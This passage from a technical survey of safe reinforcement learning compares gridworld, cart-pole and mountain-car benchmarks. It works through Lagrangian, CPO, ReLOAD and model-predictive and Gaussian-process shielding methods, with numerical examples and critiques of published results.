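The cause of the remaining violations varied by task. The table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, and gives a range where Thananjeyan and colleagues tested both versions.

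| Task | Recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|
| Maze, agent observes its position | 83–86% |
| Maze, agent sees images | 58–72% |
| Block extraction | 95–98% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, images | 0% |

In the position-based maze, the critic usually detected the danger, but either too late or when the recovery policy wasn't good enough to escape it. On the surgical robot, the critic never detected the danger before a violation. An engineer relying on the maze results would therefore have improved the recovery policy when the robot needed a better critic.

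The scores also leave out the violations in the recordings. Before training on the robot began, the critic learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which included a violation. For the position-based maze, 1,163 of the 10,000 recorded steps included one.

### A pit next door and a wall nine metres away

Even the surgical robot's actions, like those in the grids, commanded changes in position, so the robot had no speed to manage from one action to the next. In the two simplest navigation tasks, actions also moved the agent directly, and the agent observed only its position.

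Suppose a gridworld agent stands next to a pit. One of its four moves leads into the pit and the other three are safe. The agent can avoid the fall by looking one step ahead, and if it does fall, the move it just made was the cause.

A car with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 12 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is 144/12 = 12 metres. If a wall is 9 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the driver does, assuming it cannot steer around. After t seconds of full braking, the remaining distance is 9 − 12t + 3t², which reaches zero at t = 1, when the car is still moving at 6 metres per second. With 50 actions per second, the car is doomed 50 steps before the crash, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

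A two-step lookahead like the one Tappler and colleagues used would help little here. Two steps take 0.04 seconds, in which the car covers about half a metre. If the shield detects the wall only at that distance, the car hits it at about 11.8 metres per second instead of 12. To be sure of stopping the car in time, the shield would have to look ahead 100 steps, or the two seconds that braking takes.

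Learning from crashes becomes harder too. The mistake, passing the 12-metre mark without braking, happens more than 50 steps before the penalty. In the experiments of Tappler and colleagues, the penalty was 100 points for falling into a pit and half a point for each step, and the discount factor was 0.9. A crash penalty 50 steps away would then count for 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a point, which is no more than the penalty for one extra step. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise this to about 60 points.

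Such doomed states make up one sixth of all combinations of speeds up to 12 metres per second and distances up to 24 metres. Their share grows quickly with speed, because a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop.

Small problems include this difficulty only if designers build it in. In a water-tank test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve had to stay open for at least three seconds once opened, letting in up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore forbade opening it when the 100-litre tank held more than 93 litres. In their driving test, however, the car always moved 3 pixels per step and could not brake, so the agent learned only to steer.

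### Other ways in which grids are easier

In a million steps on a grid of 100 squares, an agent with 4 actions can try each action in each square 2,500 times on average. On Hopper, a million steps reach at most one in 100,000 of the 100 billion boxes in its state space, and a stumble can put the robot in a position it never reached in training. The lava world tests a mild form of this problem by moving the bridge after training.

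The safety model on a grid is often exact. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that generates the model from the grid's own definition, so the two always match. For real machines, someone has to measure friction, mass and delays. Suppose the car's shield is designed for braking of 6 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the car manages only 4. The car then needs 18 metres to stop, not the 12 calculated from the model. If the shield starts braking at 12 metres, the car hits the wall at almost 7 metres per second. On the slippery grid, an error of the same proportion, a slip probability of 0.15 instead of 0.1, would only make falls more frequent.

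Short episodes also make small risks harder to detect. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, an agent that crosses a grid in 20 steps has an accident in 2% of episodes, compared with 39% for cart-pole episodes of 500 steps. A researcher who runs 100 episodes might well overlook the problem's importance on the grid but would be very unlikely to do so on cart-pole.

Tables avoid a further source of error. Q-learning corrects one table entry without changing the others, whereas updating a neural network also changes its estimates for similar states, which can make a safe position and an unsafe one right next to it look alike. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this in their safety critic. Giving more weight to distant violations made the estimated danger rise earlier, but too much weight spread it so far from the obstacles that the estimates for safe and unsafe states barely differed.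 Some grid experiments do use neural networks, such as the small ones Leike and colleagues trained.

A simulated agent that falls into a pit returns to the start immediately, but a physical robot may have to wait for someone to clean up before it can try again. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a carton of milk while taking it out of a fridge. The study by Tappler and colleagues took about 43 million training episodes, counting both kinds of agent and all repetitions. At one minute per reset on a physical robot, the resets alone would take more than 80 years.

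Tuning takes additional episodes for each setting tried. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's threshold separately for each task, with final values between 0.05 and 0.35.

### What small tests do well

Grids are useful because they take little computation, so researchers can repeat training enough times to detect occasional failures. If training fails in one run out of ten on average, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. The chance is 41% for the five runs per condition in the 2026 shielding study and 27% for the three runs on the surgical robot.

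Experimenters also know the best possible score on a small grid, so they can tell how far an agent falls short of it and often why. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the 2017 grids to test agents that receive text descriptions. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. A detour that avoids this earns 43 on both. An agent with a visible reward of 45 has therefore taken the harmful shortcut. For a walking robot, nobody knows the highest safe reward, and a low score may come from the safety method, the learning algorithm or too little training.

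Small tests make it easier to separate such causes. Tappler and colleagues changed the layout but kept the learner, the rewards and the shielding method the same, and so found that their shield made no difference on the slippery shortcuts.

Tiny problems can be enough to prove general limits. McMahan and Zhu's hardness proof for anytime budgets needs only one state and two actions, and Vaswani and colleagues build their lower bound from many copies of a simple dilemma. Any method meant to handle all problems must handle these too, so the limits apply to it. But success on one small problem does not show that a method works in general.

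Failures in experiments are also informative, though less conclusive. Leike and colleagues describe their grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to be safe in more complicated settings. PPO-Lag's failure on the 81-square bomb grid is a warning of this kind. But poor tuning can cause a failure, and in some of the 2017 tasks the agent is evaluated by a score it never sees. A method can also provide no benefit without behaving unsafely, as with the learned shields that helped only on larger grids.

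### Which claims need further tests

A result on a grid or maze can show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, or reveal a weakness in it. Most claims about larger systems need a test that removes one of the conveniences described above.

| Claim | What a grid or maze can show | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| The program does what the proof promises | enough, if the grid meets the proof's assumptions | none for problems of the same kind |
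| The method has a particular weakness | enough, if the failure persists across seeds and settings | a larger task, to see whether the weakness matters there |
| One method is better than another | only for the layouts and sizes tested | several layouts and increasing sizes, with equal effort spent on tuning |
| The method keeps a moving machine safe | very little if the agent can stop at once | a task with momentum, where the agent must act many steps before a failure |
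| The method tolerates an inaccurate model | nothing if the model is exact | the same task with deliberately wrong friction, mass or delay |
| The method works from camera images | nothing if the agent observes its position | the same task with positions and then with images, counting the dangers the agent misses |
| The method can learn on a physical robot | very little | trials on the robot that count violations in recorded data and during tuning, as well as the time for resets |
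| The method remains affordable as problems grow | a trend over the sizes tested | samples, training time and time per action on tasks with more dimensions |

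## Cart-pole with added constraints: Lagrangian and trust-region methods

Cart-pole has momentum, unlike most gridworlds. Researchers have to add their own constraints to it, so "constrained cart-pole" refers to several different tasks, and a result on one may not apply to another.

### What the constraints limit

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control tasks with practical difficulties such as delays, noise and safety limits. In the suite's version of cart-pole, the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead rewarded the agent for pushing the cart to a target position as fast as possible. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Phung and colleagues, 2025)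 kept the usual balancing task and added a speed limit.

In *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021) use "constraint" in another sense. The designer picks states where the right behavior is known, such as a pole leaning far to the right, and prescribes the action probabilities there. The agent then doesn't have to learn this behavior. Varga et al. report that training takes only a few episodes if the designer chooses the constraints well.

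| Study | What earns reward | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | swinging the pole up | the cart stays between two points on the track |
| | | the cart's acceleration stays below a maximum |
| | | the pole turns slowly whenever it is nearly upright |
| Li and colleagues | reaching a target fast | the pole leans at most 0.2 to either side |
| Mishra and colleagues | keeping the pole up | the cart's speed is at most 0.5 |
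| Varga and colleagues | keeping the pole up | action probabilities in chosen states |

### When a constraint is a real test

A limit of 0.2 radians on the pole's angle would be a weak test in the standard balancing task because it could not distinguish a safe learning method from one that ignores safety. The limit equals about 11.5 degrees, and the episode already ends at 12. Earning the full 500 points requires keeping the pole up anyway, so ordinary PPO would learn to stay within the limit almost perfectly without being trained on the constraint.

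The same limit is a much stronger test when the agent has to hurry. To speed up without dropping the pole, the cart must let it lean forward, and a steady lean of θ allows an acceleration of g·tan θ, where g is gravitational acceleration. A lean of 0.2 radians allows about 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring the time it takes to tip the pole, the cart then needs 2 seconds to cover 2 metres and stop, but only 1.4 seconds with a lean of 0.4 radians, so the agent gains reward by breaking the limit.

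The speed limit of 0.5 is somewhere in between. In the standard cart-pole equations, one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2, so a cart starting from rest breaks the limit on the third consecutive push in the same direction. An agent that balances the pole with alternating pushes rarely exceeds the limit. But when the pole is leaning far, the agent may have to choose between catching it and staying under the limit.

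An experimenter can check how well a task tests safety by training an agent that ignores the constraint and counting its violations. If there are hardly any, the task cannot show much benefit from a safe method.

### The Lagrangian update

After each batch of episodes, a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier λ by the rule

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-b)\right),$$

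where $\hat C$ is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, b is the cost limit and η is the step size. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for doing harm.

Suppose a cart-pole agent earns one extra point for every step in which the cart moves fast. Each fast step has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 20 per episode. A fast step is then worth 1 − λ to the agent. Suppose also that each policy update changes the number of fast steps by 10 × (1 − λ), without letting it fall below zero, and that η = 0.02. Both λ and the number of fast steps stay constant when the agent takes 20 fast steps and λ = 1.

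Training starts with the right multiplier but 30 fast steps. Each row of the table follows from the one above it.

| Update | Fast steps per episode | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 28 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.61 |

The multiplier λ has been adding up the excess cost since the start, so it peaks at update 4, just as the cost drops below the limit. The agent therefore keeps slowing down and takes no fast steps by update 8. By then λ has fallen below 1, and the reward from speeding outweighs the penalty again. At update 15, the agent takes 51 fast steps, many more than at the start.

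The 16 policies average 21 fast steps, which is close to the limit, but the last policy exceeds the limit by 31. Stopping training at update 15 and deploying the latest network would therefore produce a very unsafe agent, even though the run looks almost safe on average.

### PPO-Lag, step by step

PPO-Lag applies this update to a policy that is a neural network. The agent first runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, records the rewards and costs, and updates λ from the average cost. Two more networks estimate the future reward and the future cost from each state. With their help, the agent computes the advantage of each action it took, which is how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's average behavior in that state. It then combines the two advantages:

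$$A\ =\ A_r-\lambda A_c .$$

If a push has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, its combined advantage is +1 when λ = 1 and −1 when λ = 2. The agent makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits how much a single batch can change the policy, usually by ignoring any gain from changing an action's probability by more than 20%, for example from 0.5 to above 0.6.

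This last step limits the change in behavior but does not check the cost. If λ is too low, the update can make a safe policy unsafe, and the agent can detect this only by measuring the cost of the next batch.

### CPO and its approximation

CPO does check the cost before each update. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters, and let g and q be the gradients of the expected reward and cost. CPO solves

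$$\max_{\Delta}\ g\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat C+q\cdot\Delta\le b\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\le\delta .$$

The matrix F measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. This condition defines the trust region, and δ sets its size. CPO then tests the new policy on the recorded batch and shortens the step if the estimated cost is too high. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region would bring it back within the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that reduces the cost.

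As Li and colleagues note, CPO approximates both the reward and the cost with linear functions. The true cost is curved, so a step that should end at the limit can end above it. Suppose the delivery robot with a cost limit of 0.1 stores its preference for the fast route as a single number θ and takes that route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If it takes the fast route on 20% of trips, the linear approximation predicts that raising θ by 1.875 would bring the cost to exactly 0.1. The robot would actually then take the fast route on 62% of trips, at a cost of 0.124.

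From 40%, the step to the predicted limit is much shorter and leads to a cost of 0.1006. The trust region works because it rules out long steps like the first one. The RL-SGF algorithm of Mestres and colleagues also adds a squared term to the constraint to allow for the curvature.

Sampling error can be a bigger problem than curvature. If the robot makes 100 trips per batch, a policy with a true crash rate of 13% shows a crash rate of 10% or less in about 23% of batches. In those batches, CPO would treat the policy as safe even though it breaks the limit. In longer tasks such as cart-pole, the agent also relies on a network's estimate of future cost, and if that estimate is too low, CPO allows updates it should reject. If the initial policy is unsafe, CPO can only reduce the cost over several updates, so it offers no protection at the start of training.

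### Early results on constrained cart-pole

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how hard their constraints are to satisfy by training two general-purpose agents, D4PG and DMPO, that ignored the constraints. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes with five seeds. Lowering the safety coefficient from 1 to 0 tightens the limits, and the agents committed more violations as it fell. They broke the limits on position and acceleration more often while the cart was swinging the pole up, so a single average doesn't show when in an episode violations are most common.

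These results reflect the difficulty of the task, not the quality of any safe method. In a further experiment, the agents' reward at each step was (1 − α) times the task reward plus α times the number of constraints satisfied. Violations fell quickly as α increased, but setting α too high ruined performance on the task.

The task reward is at most 1 per step. An agent that does nothing and leaves the pole hanging satisfies all three constraints and earns 3α per step, while an agent that does the task perfectly but always violates one constraint earns (1 − α) + 2α. These are equal at α = 0.5, and doing nothing earns more when α is higher. A Lagrangian method has an advantage here because it reduces the penalty again once the cost is below the limit.

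Mishra and colleagues also used a fixed penalty. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, for 200 episodes. A software layer around the environment was supposed to replace unsafe actions. The agent often broke the speed limit at first, but by episode 150 it consistently chose safe actions.

It isn't clear what caused the improvement. As Mishra and colleagues write it, the constraint depends only on the cart's current speed, which no action can change anymore, so the software layer can't use it to choose between pushes. The penalty may have helped, but an agent that simply learns to balance well also makes fewer large movements. They don't report results for an unconstrained agent, which would have been the obvious comparison, or the number of seeds. They also describe the constraint in one place as a limit on the cart's speed and in another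 as a limit on how fast the pole turns.

The experiment by Li and colleagues is a better test. They compared several versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a general-purpose algorithm that learns from stored experience. A version that received a bonus for staying safe still violated the angle limit heavily, which confirms that the limit conflicts with reaching the target fast. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier kept the pole within the limit when nothing disturbed the cart, but not when a trained opponent pushed the cart with up to half the agent's maximum force.

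The paper's own algorithm, DRAC, stayed safe with and without an opponent, and without one it also earned more reward than the Lagrangian version of SAC. DRAC also uses Lagrange multipliers, but it applies them to the worst future safety margin under attack rather than to an average cost, and it learns a separate multiplier for each state. The ordinary Lagrangian agent's failure therefore comes at least partly from the quantity it constrains. However, the comparison favors DRAC because the test opponents came from DRAC's own training, and the other agents had not trained against them.

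### Why the last policy can be bad

The swings in the fast-step example are a known weakness of Lagrangian training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) illustrates it with the problem of minimizing x·y over x while maximizing it over y, which has its solution at x = y = 0. Each simultaneous gradient update with step size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². A smaller step size slows this growth but never reverses it, although the average of all the points still converges.

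Averaging over seeds also hides the problem, so researchers can easily miss it. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several seeds looked stable, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Averaging two networks' weights generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like a mixture of the two policies. An agent could instead draw one of its stored networks at random for each episode, as the 2026 online algorithm by Liu and colleagues does, but some of them would far exceed the limit.

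Fixing the multiplier at its ideal value doesn't solve the problem either. In the fast-step example, the ideal value is λ = 1, which makes a fast step worth nothing to the agent. Zero, 20 and 50 fast steps are then equally good, so the agent has no incentive to settle at the limit.

### The optimistic update

ReLOAD replaces the current gradient in both updates by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, this means

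$$\lambda_{k+1}\ =\ \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(2\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1}-b)\right).$$

If the cost has fallen from 28 to 24, the agent treats it as 20, so the penalty stops rising before the cost crosses the limit. The policy update extrapolates in the same way, replacing the combined advantage with $2A_k-A_{k-1}$. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one of the two updates is not enough in general.

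The table applies the optimistic update to the fast-step example, with the same starting point and step sizes.

| Update | Fast steps, plain update | Fast steps, optimistic update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 51.1 | 19.4 |

The optimistic agent also overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. The extra computation is modest, since the agent keeps a copy of the previous network and evaluates both networks on the same data. Storing the old gradient would be simpler, but it comes from different states than the new one. Moskovitz and colleagues found that this shortcut worked nearly as well on a problem with only two states but did much worse on simulated robots.

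The proof that the last policy converges uses the state-action frequencies as the variables, as in the linear program for planning. It does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

In a constrained version of Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, the agent was allowed only one short visit to the left side of the screen per episode. The plain Lagrangian agent alternated between staying on the left too long and ignoring balls that fell there. The agent trained with ReLOAD waited on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball without breaking the limit.

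The table compares agents on the walker with the height limit, with results averaged over eight seeds. All the agents use the same base algorithm, IMPALA. The third method, PID control, raises the multiplier in response to the current excess, its rate of change, and the accumulated excess.

| Method | Task reward | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 361 | 5.5 |
| Fixed multiplier, averaged from earlier runs | 528 | 154 |
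| PID control | 463 | 49 |
| ReLOAD | 592 | 39 |

Less oscillation does not always mean fewer violations. The ReLOAD agent learned to walk on its knees, which satisfies both demands better than lying down or walking upright, but its average excess was higher than that of the plain Lagrangian agent, which often lay on the ground. On Reacher, a simulated arm with a velocity limit, ReLOAD raised the task reward from 450 to 962, but the excess also rose, from 117 to 210.

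### ReLOAD on cart-pole

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested ReLOAD on the Real-World RL suite's cart-pole in 12 settings, combining four safety coefficients with three cost thresholds. They compared it with three agents based on D4PG. One uses a fixed penalty, RC-D4PG is an ordinary Lagrangian method, and MetaL adjusts the multiplier's step size during training. Each cell of the table gives the task reward and then the excess over the limit, averaged over eight seeds.

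| Safety coefficient, threshold | Fixed penalty | RC-D4PG | MetaL | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.07 (hardest) | 852, 499 | 283, 124 | 851, 503 | 879, 80 |
| 0.1, 0.09 | 855, 267 | 543, 247 | 853, 254 | 873, 92 |
| 0.2, 0.09 | 857, 66 | 770, 10 | 852, 43 | 875, 76 |
| 0.3, 0.115 (easiest) | 857, under 1 | 859, under 1 | 857, under 1 | 870, 77 |

The numbers are consistent with episodes of 1,000 steps in which the threshold is the share of steps that may be unsafe. A threshold of 0.07 would then allow 70 unsafe steps, but the fixed-penalty agent in the first row took about 569. With the same safety coefficient, it took almost exactly as many under the other two thresholds, as expected, because its penalty doesn't depend on the threshold.

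ReLOAD had the smallest excess of the four agents in the six hardest settings and the largest in five of the six easier ones. Its excess was between 70 and 104 steps in every setting, so it did not satisfy the constraint on average in any of them, even where the other three agents nearly did.

Moskovitz and colleagues rank the agents by a weighted reward, and ReLOAD comes first in all 12 settings. On cart-pole, however, the weight is only about 0.036 per unsafe step, so 100 steps over the limit lower a score of more than 800 by less than 4 points. If each excess step instead lowers the score by a full point, ReLOAD is best in the seven hardest settings and loses to at least one baseline in the other five. For an engineer with a firm limit, RC-D4PG is clearly the better choice in the easiest setting.

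RC-D4PG did badly on the hard settings in both reward and safety. Its standard error of 88 points in the hardest setting means individual seeds typically differed from the average by about 250 points, so a single run would have been weak evidence of its average performance. One possible cause is that RC-D4PG updates its multiplier using costs from episodes throughout training, many of which come from outdated policies. This makes the multiplier respond even later than in the fast-step example.

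These results don't show that the optimistic update was responsible for ReLOAD's lead. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the suite's thresholds are extreme enough to prevent oscillation. ReLOAD also used DMPO as its base algorithm, while the baselines used D4PG. Its task reward of 870 to 879 exceeds the roughly 860 that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured in 2020 for both algorithms without constraints. A constraint can only lower the highest possible reward, so at least part of the lead must come from differences in training or evaluation.

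A fairer comparison used DMPO as the base algorithm for every method, on easier settings of the suite. In that comparison, ReLOAD did better than the plain Lagrangian version and about as well as a method that treats reward and safety as separate objectives.

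## Cart-pole and mountain car with shields and learned models

Lagrangian and CPO agents learn which states are dangerous mostly by entering them. An agent with a model of the cart can instead try each action on the model first. This works well on small control tasks, but the designer has to supply much more than a cost limit.

### Testing each action before taking it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding (MPS) for deterministic systems with known equations of motion. The agent has a learned policy, which can be any neural network, and a backup policy with an invariant set, a set of states that the backup policy never leaves once inside. Before each action, the shield simulates one step with the learned policy and then up to N steps with the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches the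 invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the agent takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy.

The earlier car drives at 12 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop. Its backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set contains the states in which the car stands still. The shield allows an action only if the backup policy can still stop the car before it hits a wall, so a car that starts in the invariant set can always stop in time. With a wall 13 metres ahead, one more step of 0.02 seconds at full speed leaves 12.76 metres, so the shield lets the car drive on. At 12.1 metres, one more step would leave only 11.86 metres, so the shield brakes.

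The shield checks only the state the agent is about to enter, so it doesn't need a grid of all states. Each check takes at most about N simulated steps. If a check takes too long, the shield can safely switch to the backup policy.

For cart-pole, the backup policy uses a small neural network to bring the cart to rest with the pole upright, then a linear controller to keep it there. The controller balances the pole wherever the cart is, so the invariant set moves with the cart. Bastani computed this set from a polynomial approximation of the physics, so the proof has the same gap as Zhu and colleagues' proof for the pendulum.

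The task was to move right at a speed of 0.1 while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Without a shield, the learned policy was safe in all 100 test runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on. In runs of 1,000 steps, its safety probability fell to almost zero. The shielded agent's safety probability was 100% at both lengths, but it earned less reward. A version without the recovery network was equally safe but covered the least distance, because the cart could never leave the invariant set.

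Bastani defines the safety probability as the share of visited states that are safe. A value near zero doesn't fit this definition, because the first 200 steps were safe in the shorter test, so at least a fifth of the states in a 1,000-step run should be safe. The value would make sense as the share of safe episodes.

### Replacing the known equations with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies the same idea to systems whose motion the agent has to learn. A separate Gaussian process for each state variable predicts how much that variable will change in the next step and how uncertain the prediction is, so cart-pole, which has four state variables, needs four Gaussian processes.

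Because the model is uncertain, the shield predicts a cloud of possible states for each future step instead of a single path. It approximates each cloud by a Gaussian distribution and draws an ellipsoid around the likely states. The learned policy's action goes ahead only if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe set and the last one lies within the invariant set. For a variable with limits $a_i$ and $b_i$, predicted mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the test is

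$$a_i\ \le\ \mu_i-z\sigma_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_i+z\sigma_i\ \le\ b_i ,$$

where z sets the level of caution and is 3.82 by default. Suppose the model predicts a lean of 0.15 radians with a standard deviation of 0.01. The upper end is then 0.188, which is below the limit of about 0.21, so the test succeeds. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper end is 0.226 and the backup policy takes over. As the agent collects data, the standard deviation shrinks and the shield allows more.

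The agent improves its policy entirely inside the learned model, so its mistakes there do not harm the real cart. It picks states it has visited before and imagines 16 steps from each. If an imagined run enters an unsafe state, the run ends and the agent receives no further reward from it.

The safety proof depends on several assumptions:

- The designer supplies a linear backup policy and an invariant set that it never leaves under any allowed disturbance or noise.
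- Every episode starts inside this set.
- The true motion stays within the model's uncertainty.
- The clouds of possible states are close to Gaussian.

Goodall tested the last assumption with 5,000 simulated futures per task. On cart-pole and mountain car, the simulated futures passed the statistical tests at most steps. On the obstacle tasks, they failed at every step from the 12th to the 20th, though with so many samples the tests detect even small deviations.

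If each check fails with probability at most 0.0001, the failure probabilities over a 200-step episode add up to at most 0.02, so the paper's lower bound on the safety probability for cart-pole is 0.98. For mountain car, with 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.9.

The actual guarantee may be weaker, because the value of z comes from the formula for a single variable. The chance that one Gaussian variable lies more than 3.82 standard deviations above its mean is below 1 in 10,000, but a four-dimensional ellipsoid of the same radius leaves out about 56 in 10,000 possible states.

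### Results on nine small tasks

Goodall compared the Gaussian-process shield with CPO, PPO-Lag, MPS and Dynamic MPS (DMPS). DMPS is a 2024 extension of MPS that searches for a safe action that also earns reward, instead of always using the fixed backup policy. The table shows average returns over five seeds at the end of training, with safety probabilities in brackets for CPO and PPO-Lag. All three shields had a safety probability of 1.000 on every task.

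| Task | GP shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.000) | 188 (0.910) |
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| Mountain car with a wall | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
| Obstacle 2, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
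| Obstacle 3, with a boundary | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) |
| Obstacle 4, two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| The same in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) |

The comparison was uneven. MPS and DMPS used the exact equations and ran without noise or disturbances, while CPO and PPO-Lag had no model, backup policy or invariant set. The table may also contain a copying error, because CPO and PPO-Lag each have the same return and standard error on both of the last two obstacle tasks, although the goals are in different places.

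The Gaussian-process shield had the highest return of the three shields on five tasks, but its lead over DMPS was large and clearly exceeded the standard errors only on mountain car.

In that task, the car must not hit a wall at position −1.2, at the top of the left slope, but it has to climb the same slope to gather speed. With the standard force, a car that starts at −0.4 and keeps pushing left at full force hits the wall. It only needs to back up to about −0.7 before it can reach the goal at full force, so a safe policy can get nearly as much reward as an unsafe one.

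CPO's return of −30.4 means it rarely, if ever, reached the goal. PPO-Lag's return of 73.2 has a standard error of 18.7, which is consistent with four runs scoring about 92 and one scoring about 0.

The shields did worst compared with the unshielded methods on the moving cart-pole task. According to the main text, the agent earns a point for each step at a speed of at least 0.1, but the appendix lists position instead of speed. Goodall sees a trade-off between reward and safety in this task.

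However, a pole can stay upright on a cart that moves at a constant speed. At 0.1 units per second, the cart covers only 0.4 units in 200 steps, and its track extends 2.4 units to either side. A safe policy could therefore earn close to 200. It could also earn this much under the appendix's version, by balancing the pole slightly to the right of the centre.

These particular shields therefore cause most of the loss in reward. Goodall's backup policy always returns the cart to the centre of the track, whereas Bastani's balances the pole wherever the cart is. The farther the cart moves from the centre, the more likely the shield is to pull it back.

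Goodall attributes the violations of CPO and PPO-Lag to their limiting cost only on average, but this explains little of PPO-Lag's result. Both methods had a cost limit of 0.01, and a cart-pole episode ends at its first violation, so at a cost of 1 per violation the limit allowed each method about one unsafe episode in 100. On the moving task, CPO had two and PPO-Lag had 19. PPO-Lag also broke the road's speed limit in every episode, so it did not satisfy even the average constraint.

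### Fast learning, with violations at the start

On cart-pole, the policy trained inside the Gaussian-process model reached the top score more than ten times as fast as CPO and PPO-Lag. Goodall tested the policy without the shield for this comparison, so the score reflects what the policy had learned. On mountain car, the agent improved quickly once the model became accurate.

Before that point, the agent violated the constraints. An inaccurate model can predict a safe return to the invariant set when none exists, which leads the shield to approve a dangerous action. The perfect safety probabilities in the table describe only the end of training. Training also starts with random experience, which the model needs to make its first predictions.

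The shield remains necessary after training. On its own, the final policy was still unsafe on tasks where risky behavior earned more.

### How long one check takes

An alternative to computing ellipsoids is to draw many random futures from the model and check that all of them are safe. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the risk is at most ε, this takes about

$$K\ =\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\varepsilon)\right)}+1$$

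samples. Goodall gives a figure of 46,000 for a tolerance of ε = 0.00001 and 99% confidence. The formula gives 46,000 for a tolerance of 0.0001 and about 460,000 for the printed one. The safety bounds of 0.98 and 0.9 also fit 0.0001, so the printed tolerance is probably a misprint.

With ellipsoids, a smaller tolerance takes no extra computation. Reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 only makes each ellipsoid about 15% wider.

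The table shows running times in seconds on cart-pole, with a model built from 1,000 data points.

| Recovery steps | Ellipsoids | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 2.16 | 3.16 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 115.8 |

Even 5,000 samples only establish a tolerance of about 0.001. The software condensed a larger dataset of 5,000 points to 500. For this dataset, a check with 100 recovery steps took 10.4 seconds with ellipsoids and 800 seconds with 5,000 samples.

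Goodall describes these figures as the running time of action selection, but doesn't say how many actions each figure covers or whether it includes compiling the program. If each figure is for a single action, the shield is far too slow for a physical cart, because a 1.65-second check takes about 80 times as long as the 0.02 seconds between cart-pole actions. If the figures include a one-off compilation, later checks could be much faster. The comparison between ellipsoids and sampling is therefore more useful than the absolute times.

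A full training run took between several hours and a day. Goodall expects Gaussian processes to become too demanding beyond about 20 state variables.

### One policy for thirty possible models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also begins with a Gaussian-process model, but uses it to choose a whole policy for each episode instead of checking single actions. The method, SBSRL, is designed to keep the expected total cost of every policy it uses during training within a limit.

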